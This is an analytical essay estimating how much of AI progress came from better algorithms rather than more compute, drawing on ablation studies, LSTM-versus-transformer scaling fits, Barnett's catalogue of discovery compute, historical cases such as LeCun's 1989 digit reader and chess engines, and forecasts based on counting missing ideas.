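People usually quote the gain from a new method as a single number, which is fine when the method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Some methods are scale-dependent improvements, meaning their gain grows with compute, so a single number means little without the size of the training run. The gain cannot be expressed as a number at all if the old method levels off below the new one's performance, because no amount of compute would let it catch up.

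### The earlier estimate: 22,000-fold

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result measured how well a model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection that researchers had used for decades. They started from a scaling law for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

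loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. To represent better methods, the paper multiplies N and D by factors that grow at a steady yearly rate. A 2020 model then counts as if it were larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to a single rate for compute.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that pace, a 22,000-fold gain takes about ten years, or a little over fourteen halvings. Later papers usually quote this gain for 2012 to 2023, though Ho and colleagues dated it from 2014, the year of the earliest model in their data whose training compute is known. The figure is much less precise than it looks, because over ten years the slow end of the interval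 would give a gain of about 340-fold and the fast end about 100-million-fold.

Ho and colleagues called their estimate of a 22,000-fold gain a naive extrapolation, and their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They had few models from before 2017, and better methods tended to arrive together with bigger machines, so their effects are hard to separate. Their approach also counts better training text as a better algorithm.

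They estimate that the transformer itself gave only a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. That is about a fifth of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. They also estimate that the training compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold over the same period. So even on the highest of the usual estimates, computing power contributed more than methods did.

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that progress happens at a steady yearly rate. They also tried versions in which the exponents α and β could change over time, to allow for improvements that depend on scale, and these fitted almost as well. They could not tell from the data whether methods had improved steadily or whether a few big changes had become more valuable as models grew.

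### Putting old parts back into a new model

Experiments can separate those two possibilities. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. Their revised second version, dated November 11, 2026, gives a total of 3,360-fold and is the one to use, though their abstract published with ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives 6,930-fold.

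The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a working system to see how much worse it gets. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older part at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer part | What it does | Gain over the older part |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
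| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Sets the size of each parameter's adjustments | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Transforms numbers inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains together overstates their joint effect. When the team put four older parts back at once, the individual results implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. Going all the way back to an LSTM reduced efficiency 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. Parts developed together work better together, so an old part may well do worse in a modern model than it did in its original one. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car.

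Some innovations are hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates of their gains from other papers: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), threefold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total gain of about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is 290 times larger.

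These numbers understate the importance of some small inventions. AdamW, a variant of the Adam algorithm, shows a gain of only 1.67, but the team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent when processing more than 128 training examples at a time.

### LSTMs and transformers as they grow

The team then trained a series of LSTMs and a series of transformers, with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They assumed that 1.9 of the loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. For the rest, they fitted these curves, where C is training compute:

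- Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The small difference between the exponents matters because ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable loss by 19% for the transformer and by 14% for the LSTM, and the gap compounds with every further factor of ten. A transformer close to the 2017 design had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the change in the exponent came with the transformer itself, and later refinements barely affected it.

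Setting the two curves equal gives the gain at any scale.

| Compute for the modern transformer (FLOP) | Compute for an LSTM with the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 540 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 47,000 |

The experiments stop at around 10¹⁷ operations, and all results beyond that are extrapolated. The fourth row corresponds to the team's headline figure of 3,360-fold, which they calculated for a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. The row shows 3,600 because the published exponents are rounded.

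Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352 in the 3,360-fold total. Rebalancing model size and data accounts for another factor of 3.7. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had used their scaling laws to recommend putting most extra compute into larger models, but DeepMind's researchers showed in 2022 that this left the models with too little training text. All the other tested changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two changes account for 88% of the total.

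By the end of 2017, researchers already had the transformer, and the later improvements in this account multiply to less than a tenfold gain. In 2012, they still lacked nearly all of the gains that came from new methods.

The two totals, 3,360 and 22,000, still differ by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. The totals do not really conflict, because the earlier estimate had such a wide interval. The two accounts differ on how the gain arose, and here the experiments are more convincing than a formula that assumed steady progress.

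### Progress compared with what?

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers trained a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with much more compute but no new ideas, their methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models would have a constant twofold advantage, so the rate of progress would be zero.

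*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, gives a simpler example, in which everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then invents nothing until 2025. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the method of Ho and colleagues would record a further tenfold improvement over those seven years, or 39% a year, even though the algorithms had not changed.

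The methods of 2023 were thousands of times better than those of 2012 only when run on the computers of 2023. A researcher in 2012 who received the transformer paper and tried the design on a small machine would have measured a gain of perhaps sixfold, or less without the later refinements. That is a good result, but the researcher would have learned little from it about what the design could do on larger machines.

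### A model of 2023 with the methods of 2012

The estimates below show what it would have taken to match a large 2023 model, trained with 10²⁵ operations, using only the methods of 2012. At the 25% utilisation assumed earlier, the supercomputer Titan would have done about 2.1 × 10²³ useful operations a year. The prices use the same costs for Titan as before and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Assumed gain from later methods | Compute needed (FLOP) | Years on one Titan | Cost |
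|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (methods of 2023) | 10²⁵ | 47 | $850 million |
| 3,360-fold | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 158,000 | $2.9 trillion |
| 22,000-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1 million | $19 trillion |

Without the later methods, the cost would have been trillions of dollars, and the higher estimate exceeds US GDP for that year.

The second row, though, applies the 3,360-fold gain for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations to a run nearly 800 times larger. At 10²⁵ operations, the fitted curves give a gain of about 47,000-fold, or 2.2 million years on Titan. The newer study therefore gives the lower total at 1.3 × 10²² operations but the higher one at 10²⁵, which is a good reason to state the scale with either number.

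I would not want to defend any of these figures to within a factor of ten.

The experiments stop about eight orders of magnitude short of 10²⁵ operations, and extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, their total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

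The comparison may also underrate LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time learning how to scale up LSTMs, and the team acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap. A government with billions to spend in 2012 would presumably have tried to find those settings.

Other problems bias the estimate the opposite way, in favour of LSTMs. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and LSTMs do worst on long text, so two models with the same loss on short passages could perform very differently on a whole report. The 25% utilisation is also optimistic for an LSTM, which cannot make full use of a parallel computer. LSTMs might stop improving beyond some size.

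At twenty tokens per parameter, a run of 3.4 × 10²⁸ operations would also need about 330 trillion tokens of text. That is nearly sixty times what the 2023 model needs and far more than Common Crawl's 2012 collection contained. Nobody could have carried out the runs in the second or third row of that table, though "years on Titan" is still a useful unit for comparing estimates.

### Gains since GPT-2

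GPT-2, from 2019, was already a transformer, so comparisons with it leave out the largest single change, the transformer itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and they credit better algorithms. Training time also falls when engineers keep the chips busier, even if the number of operations stays the same, so the 700-fold fall may be compatible with gains of less than tenfold since the transformer.

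Nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes roughly sixfold of this to cheaper hardware, fivefold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to better use of the chips and eightfold to better data, as nanochat learned from carefully selected educational pages.

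The breakdown is a guess by someone who admits they have no experience training language models, but it shows how a very large saving can coexist with modest progress in the algorithms themselves. If it is roughly right, a team in 2019 could have gotten much of the benefit by choosing better training text, without any new design.

### Differences between developers

Published methods are only part of what developers know. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure the unpublished part. They related the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. They attributed the differences that these factors could not explain to the individual model.

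Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared across developers reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5. Differences between developers were larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 61 times as much. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, a model near the top of the efficiency range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

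Microsoft's figure counts only the compute that went into its small Phi models, even though they learned partly from text that larger models had written. A team in 2017 could not have used this method, because it had no larger model to write the text.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered most at the frontier. The training compute of the best-scoring models rose about 5,000-fold, and higher compute explained 80–90% of their performance. The 5,000-fold figure looks too high if it measures the increase from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the two models they compare. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷, far above the 10²⁶ typical of frontier models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. But even a 500-fold increase, a tenth of the claimed growth, would be far more than 7.5-fold.

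New methods contributed much more at lower levels of performance. The compute that major developers needed to score about 15%, after adjusting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold. The relative importance of methods and compute therefore depends on whether the aim is to reach a new level of performance or to reach an old one with less compute. People who say that later progress was "just scaling" usually mean reaching new levels, and the study mostly supports them on that.

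It is less useful for judging earlier dates, because every model in it came out after the transformer, the scaling laws and training on human feedback. We therefore cannot use it to determine what a developer without those would have achieved.

### Efficiency and new abilities

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute a new method saves in reaching a level of performance that the older method could also reach. It cannot be used to measure progress when a model does something that earlier models could not do with any amount of compute.

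In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates efficiency from capability in a model of whether AI could speed up AI research without more chips or people. Efficiency is research output per unit of compute on tasks AI already performs, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. Many economic models merge them, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible.

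In this scheme, doing the same task better counts as efficiency, though most people wouldn't use the word that way. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, but published estimates differ by about a factor of ten. For capability, Tadepalli uses the length of the longest software and research tasks that models complete half the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli adopts an estimate that better methods account for 46% of this growth and compute for the rest.

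Task length is a rough measure of capability, since some short tasks are very hard, but the distinction still matters for hindsight claims about 2020. Two of the eight ideas behind current language models, training on human feedback and reinforcement learning on reasoning, hardly count toward the 3,360-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, though reasoning models use more computation for each answer. It is much harder to estimate how much extra training on text prediction would match the effect of training a model to follow instructions, and the question may not have an answer.

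Even an enormous LSTM trained to the same loss as GPT-4's first stage would still have been a text predictor, and researchers would have had to work out how to turn it into an assistant.

### Re-running old problems

Another approach is to solve an old problem again with new methods. In 2022 Karpathy did this with the network that LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. The original training took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's version took 90 seconds on a laptop.

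The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy made substitutes from a later collection. The rebuilt network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, somewhat fewer than the 102 in the 1989 paper. Karpathy then added later methods one after another:

| Version | Errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern measure of error during training | 87 |
| AdamW | 72 |
| Training images shifted by a pixel at random | 43 |
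| Dropout (switching off random parts during training) and a simpler activation function | 32 |

The new methods cut errors by about 60% with the same images and a network of the same size. Training took almost four times as long, so it would have taken nearly twelve days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. LeCun's team could have managed that. More data could also have helped them. Training on about seven times as many images reduced the errors to 54 with the old methods and 24 with the new ones.

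After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. An image transformer of about the same size did worse than the old design. Further progress would have needed a larger network, and so a faster computer. This fits the results for language models, where the most important later invention also gave little of its benefit at small scale.

New methods also reduced the compute needed for image recognition. Ho and colleagues report that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented later networks and found in 2020 that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment on programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Researchers ran 2019 programs on a 1999 computer, and programs from the early 2000s on a 2019 computer. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better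 methods had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

With modern methods, a computer could have beaten the world chess champion before 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using 480 special-purpose chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program, Stockfish 8. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played older programs and slowed-down copies of itself, limiting how many positions it could examine, and then matched those limits to the speeds of old processors.

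Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions a second, and a 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run 70 million. So with later software, an ordinary computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke noted in the follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, that Stockfish would have played at about 3,000 on a typical 1997 desktop.

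Hippke estimates that better chess software was worth at most 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, or a little over ten years of hardware progress. The gain is smaller on still older machines, because a very slow computer can't examine enough positions for better software to help much. Hippke didn't run the program on a real 486, and the simulation gave the slow machines as much memory as the fast ones, which makes the slow machines look stronger than they were. An error of a few years would still leave most of the ten-year gain.

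Chess is about the best case for the claim that "the hardware was already good enough." The rules never changed, the rating scale allows a fair comparison, and the finished program, Stockfish, fits on an old 486. However, Stockfish's developers chose its methods by playing enormous numbers of test games on far faster computers.

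## Could the missing methods have been found on the computers of the time?

Stockfish's developers tested each change because nobody can tell by looking at a new rule whether it makes a chess program stronger. AI researchers are in the same position, and their experiments cost more. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation, later named four things that had held neural networks back. The labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers had chosen the starting values of their networks badly, and they had used the wrong type of non-linearity, the function that each unit applies to its input.

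The last two are easy to fix once somebody knows the answer. The better non-linearity takes one line of code, which outputs zero if the input is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. But when Karpathy made only that change in his copy of LeCun's 1989 network, he saw no substantial gain. A researcher who tried it in 1989 would probably have dropped it.

When a method fails on a small machine, it is hard to tell why. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, once hoped that a large enough random network would organise itself. In a recollection reprinted in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, he concluded that either the idea was bad or it needed thousands or millions of neurons. He never found out which, because he could not afford to build a machine that large.

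### What the published experiments used

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the first systematic estimate of how much computing power it takes to find a method. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI research by limiting access to computers, but the figures are just as useful for judging whether earlier researchers could have found the missing methods on the computers they had.

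Barnett listed 36 methods used in the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers had described them in detail, and of three earlier models they grew out of. For each method, Barnett found the original paper, added up the operations spent on every model trained in it, and noted the combined speed of the chips. The total for the transformer paper is 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, all on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which had a combined peak speed of 84.8 trillion operations a second.

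Nine of the 36 methods needed a negligible number of operations to find. Most of these do the same arithmetic faster or divide it among more chips, so researchers can check the answer without training a whole model, though some need thousands of chips for a short test.

Counting the entries in Barnett's catalogue gives the share that fits under various limits, if each method has the whole allowance to itself:

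| Limit on operations per method | Methods within the limit | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 11 | 31% |
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 39% |
| 10²¹ (about GPT-2) | 18 | 50% |
| 10²² | 24 | 67% |
| 10²³ | 29 | 81% |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | 100% |

Barnett also found that about half of the methods would have been possible on eight H100s. This finding is less certain, because the catalogue gives the hardware speed for only 23 methods, 13 of which would have fit. Of the 13 methods with no listed speed, 12 used more than 2 × 10²¹ operations each, so they probably ran on big machines. If none of the methods without a listed speed would have fit, the share falls to 36%.

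Excluding the nine methods that needed little computation, the number of operations behind a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. Researchers may have found the easy ideas first, or they may have used whatever machines they had and could have managed with less.

### The same experiments on older machines

In 2012, the supercomputer Titan could have run the transformer experiments in about an hour and forty minutes. They needed 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and at the 25% utilisation assumed before, Titan did 6.75 × 10¹⁵ a second. The AlexNet team's two GTX 580 gaming cards, at 25% of their combined peak of 3.2 × 10¹² operations a second, would have taken about nineteen months.

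The same division for three other methods in the catalogue gives:

| Method and year | Operations | Two GTX 580s (2012) | Titan (2012) | Eight P100s (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of cutting text into tokens (2015) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 4 months | 22 minutes | 5 days |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 19 months | 1.6 hours | 22 days |
| SwiGLU (2020) | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 22 years | 23 hours | 10 months |
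| DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and text (2022) | 1.05 × 10²³ | 4,200 years | 6 months | 157 years |

A university group in 2012 could have tried the transformer without Titan. Fifty-three GTX 580s match the peak speed of the eight P100s and would have cost about $16,000 at $300 each. The group would have had to split the larger model in the transformer paper between cards, which would have been awkward. A GTX 580 had at most three gigabytes of memory, and that model needs more than that just for its parameters and the numbers the training algorithm keeps about them.

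The catalogue adds up to 1.49 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly what one Titan supercomputer would have done in its seven-year life, for $127 million including electricity. In 2017, the same work would have taken about 2,200 machines, each with eight P100 GPUs, a year. Nvidia sold such machines ready-made for $129,000 each, so the full set would have cost about $290 million, which Google could have afforded.

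In 1990 even the transformer experiments would have been impractical. A supercomputer sustaining a billion operations a second would have needed nearly 1,300 years to run them. Using 180 such machines for seven years would have cost $3.6 billion, and the result would have been a slightly better translation program.

### The experiments that failed

These figures estimate the computing power needed to find a method when you already know where to look. As Barnett points out, the catalogue covers only the experiments reported for methods that worked. It leaves out failed attempts, the earlier research each method built on, post-training, and most of the later, larger runs that showed the method still helped in a big model. The computing power needed could still have been lower than these figures, because researchers with less of it would have run smaller tests and stopped the bad ones sooner.

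Company spending gives some idea of how much it costs to search for new methods. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research with what they spent on training the models they released. The final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the much smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on trial runs, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu infer that a competitor who learns what worked could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, companies that follow others should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share was much larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly larger, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

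A past team that "just" trains the right model would be a competitor of this kind, copying from the future. If the team had to search as OpenAI did, the $12 billion run on Titans would have come with more than $100 billion of other computing, hundreds of times the catalogue's $127 million. The catalogue figure is surely too low, because it includes no failures. The figure based on OpenAI's ratio is probably too high, because that ratio includes research unrelated to the released models. The true cost of discovery is somewhere between the two, and nobody has measured it.

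Whether more or better researchers could have made up for slow computers depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this for AI companies. In its basic model, the two are strong substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the need to scale up experiments as the largest AI models grow, they can hardly replace each other. The data on wages and research computing are thin, so the answer depends on the choice of model. If the second model is right, a thousand brilliant researchers in 1990 could have done little to make up for slow computers.

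### Methods that look bad in small models

Which model is right depends on whether small experiments give the same results as large ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides new methods into two kinds. Compute-independent methods help models of every size about equally, while compute-dependent methods, an extreme case of scale-dependent improvements, help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them.

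The team tested some of each by training small copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps. They added one method at a time and worked out its compute-equivalent gain from the number of steps the model needed to match the plain version. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
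|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (attention arranged to suit a GPU's memory) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares some of attention's stored numbers) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classed the top three methods as compute-independent and the bottom two as compute-dependent. A researcher limited to the smaller model would have kept layer normalisation and rejected sparse attention, because sparse attention nearly doubled the training that model needed. In the larger model, it increased the training needed only slightly.

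The table doesn't support the labels as clearly as the team suggests. The combined gain of the "independent" methods halved when the model only doubled in size, and two sizes are not enough to show where it would settle. The larger model's results also seem to contain an error. Sparse attention and multi-query attention both finished with a lower loss than the plain version, which by the study's definition should give a gain of at least 1, not 0.96 and 0.93. If the losses are right, both methods had already begun to help. The runs were also short, given that full training of the larger model takes about 600,000 steps.

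A compute-dependent method can still be discoverable with limited compute. Sanderson and colleagues classify the transformer as compute-dependent, but by their reading of the 2017 transformer paper, it already beat its rivals at translation with at least twenty times less compute. Eight chips were enough to reveal this advantage. Researchers described the basic idea behind mixture-of-experts designs in 1991, but according to the team, the largest benefits come in models trained with more than 10²³ operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used.

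FlashAttention could not have been invented in 1990, because it exploits the difference between the fast and slow memory on a modern GPU, and no such chip existed then. It does not change results and barely reduced the number of training steps, but it cut training time by a fifth in the smaller model and a third in the larger one.

### Do ideas follow computing power?

MIT FutureTech goes further, arguing that methods and data are both "downstream of compute", so with more computing power, earlier researchers might have found the remaining methods sooner. Impressive results would have shown which directions were worth pursuing, favored designs that use computing power well, and attracted people, customers and money.

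There is decent evidence that limited computing power held back work on neural networks. According to the *Scrapbook*, Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, gave up on them in the 1980s because he lacked computing power. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said serious researchers abandoned the method in the 1990s because computers were too slow and data sets too small. People said similar things before neural networks had succeeded, so these accounts are probably not just the winners flattering their own idea. A 1989 article reprinted in Popular Science's *From the archives* credited that decade's revival of neural networks to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules.

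The economist Robin Hanson noted on his blog Overcoming Bias that hardware and algorithms seem to improve at roughly similar rates, which is odd because huge companies make chips while scattered individuals think up algorithms. On one production-planning problem, fifteen years of progress gave a 43-million-fold speed-up, about 1,000-fold from processors and 43,000-fold from algorithms. Hanson's favoured explanation was that there are always plenty of decent ideas around, and better hardware lets people try more of them. He later added that people may already know the better algorithm but have machines too small to benefit from it.

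Ideas could follow hardware for two reasons, which have opposite implications for a hindsight claim. Researchers may have needed better machines to discover a method, or they may have already known the method and needed better machines to make use of it. The knowledge was missing only in the first case. Gundlach and colleagues come close to the second explanation when they suggest that growing compute, more than the passage of time, may account for most measured progress since the transformer.

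Hanson's theory also predicted that parallel algorithms would keep improving while progress on step-by-step ones would slow, because chips were gaining more from parallelism than from doing each step faster. The move from LSTMs to transformers seems to fit this prediction, but one case is weak evidence. A common cause, such as more researchers and better communication, could also have led hardware and algorithms to improve together.

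### A digit reader in 1964

Researchers missed backpropagation, an important idea, for decades while they had machines that could run it. That should not have happened if ideas follow computing power.

The fastest computer of 1964, the CDC 6600, could have trained LeCun's 1989 digit reader in about eighteen hours. One pass through the network takes about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition. Learning from an image takes about three times as many operations as just reading it, or about 384,000. The network trained on 167,693 images, counting repeats, for a total of about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. The CDC 6600 could do roughly a million operations a second.

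Some successes of that era needed more computation. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s that learned by playing itself, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations, or more than seven months on a CDC 6600. That machine cost millions of dollars and its owners needed it to design bombs, but a well-connected researcher could surely have used it for one weekend.

Around 1960, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had a single layer learning by gradual correction, but they spent years failing to train two layers. Their units output only one of two values, because people thought real neurons worked that way, whereas backpropagation needs smooth units, so that a small change in a parameter makes a small change in the output. Widrow said later that they would have given their eye teeth for backpropagation. The mathematics was available, and control engineers were using something very close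 to it to plan trajectories.

Faster computers might have helped a little, by showing that another common fear, that backpropagation would get stuck at a poor solution, was exaggerated. But Hinton's delay in trying it had nothing to do with the price of computers. He heard about it from David Rumelhart in 1982, explained why he thought it wouldn't work, and worked for more than a year on a rival method before writing the program, which took him a weekend.

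Attention may be a similar case. Boureille's tiny transformer ran on a 1970s computer, and hammer32's *MacMind* describes training one of the same size on a 1989 Macintosh. But a toy result like that would hardly have persuaded anyone to spend heavily on a larger network.

The digit reader has the same limitation. With backpropagation in 1964, neural networks might have reached their 1989 state twenty years early and then stopped advancing. AlexNet took about six days to train on two graphics cards. Assuming 25% utilisation, that is around 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take 13,000 years on a CDC 6600.

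### When only the idea was missing

It is therefore fair to say that only the idea was missing for a digit reader in 1964. The same is nearly true of a transformer for translation in 2012. The chips cost $16,000 and plenty of translated text existed, but the team would have needed several ideas, including attention, and would have had to find them among all the ones that don't work.

The knowledge that made people willing to build GPT-3 and its successors could not realistically have been found on the computers of the time. That knowledge consisted of measurements, chiefly the scaling laws. A few people in 2012 did guess that bigger would be better. But learning DeepMind's 2022 rule from experiments on the same scale would have required the world's fastest supercomputer for six months, as well as a kind of network that nobody had invented yet.

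## Can the remaining research be estimated by counting missing ideas?

The earlier table breaks current language models into eight ideas, while Barnett's catalogue lists 36 methods for the first stage of training alone. Neither is wrong, but the difference complicates estimating the remaining research by listing the ideas AGI needs, crossing off those researchers already had, and counting the rest.

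Forecasters have tried several ways of counting missing ideas to predict when AGI would arrive, and enough time has passed to see how well some of these methods worked.

### A list of insights and a guess at the total

In 2018 the research group Median Group compiled a list of major technical insights in the history of AI, starting in China's Han dynasty. It then built an interactive model in which the user guesses what percentage of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. An insight here is an advance in understanding that lets a system do more without more resources, which is close to what "remaining research" means.

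In its simplest form, the arithmetic assumes that insights arrive at a steady rate. If people found a share s of them in T years, the rest will take T × (1 − s)/s years. Suppose the search began in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, so that T was 62 years in 2018:

| Guess at the share found by 2018 | Years still needed | Finishing date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 558 | 2576 |
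| 50% | 62 | 2080 |
| 80% | 16 | 2034 |
| 90% | 7 | 2025 |
| 95% | 3 | 2021 |

The forecast is little more than a guess about the share of needed insights already found, converted into years. Listing past insights carefully barely improves it, because the list can't show how many are still missing. The forecast also depends on the starting date. Someone who counted from the Han dynasty, about 2,000 years ago, and guessed that 50% of the insights had been found would predict another 2,000 years of research.

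In hindsight, we can count the ideas needed, at least for a particular system, rather than guess the number. The eight ideas in the earlier table first appeared between 1948 and 2022, so we can ask what a forecaster who knew the correct total would have predicted.

| Date of forecast | Ideas published | Years since 1948 | Predicted date of the eighth idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2 | 42 | 2116 |
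| 2012 | 3 | 64 | 2119 |
| January 2017 | 4 | 69 | 2086 |
| December 2017 | 7 | 69 | 2027 |
| 2020 | 7 | 72 | 2030 |

The eighth idea arrived in 2022, so even a forecaster who knew how many ideas were missing would have been off by about a century in 2012 and by more than sixty years at the start of 2017. Three ideas then arrived within twelve months, and the forecast became quite good. A longer list would make the forecast somewhat less erratic, but the much faster pace of publishing in the 2010s than in the 1950s would still cause errors.

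### Asking experts how far they have come

A forecaster can ask researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their field has covered, instead of listing the missing ideas. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, began asking people with about twenty years in a field this question in 2012, about the progress made in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he put his own area, the use of probability in AI, at 5–10%, and concluded that there was probably at least a century to go at current rates.

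Hanson wanted people to judge each field as they had thought of it twenty years earlier. This is a sensible precaution, because anyone looking back can define a field by whatever went well.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects the answers Hanson received up to 2017. Some of them appear below, with the number of years still needed if progress continued at the same rate. This is twenty years divided by the share covered, minus those twenty years.

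| Expert and year | Field | Covered in 20 years | Years still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robots grasping objects | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | 0 |

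AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) did this calculation for each answer and got a median of 372 years from 2020. Mitchell's answer matches the median, since 380 years from 2012 is 372 years from 2020.

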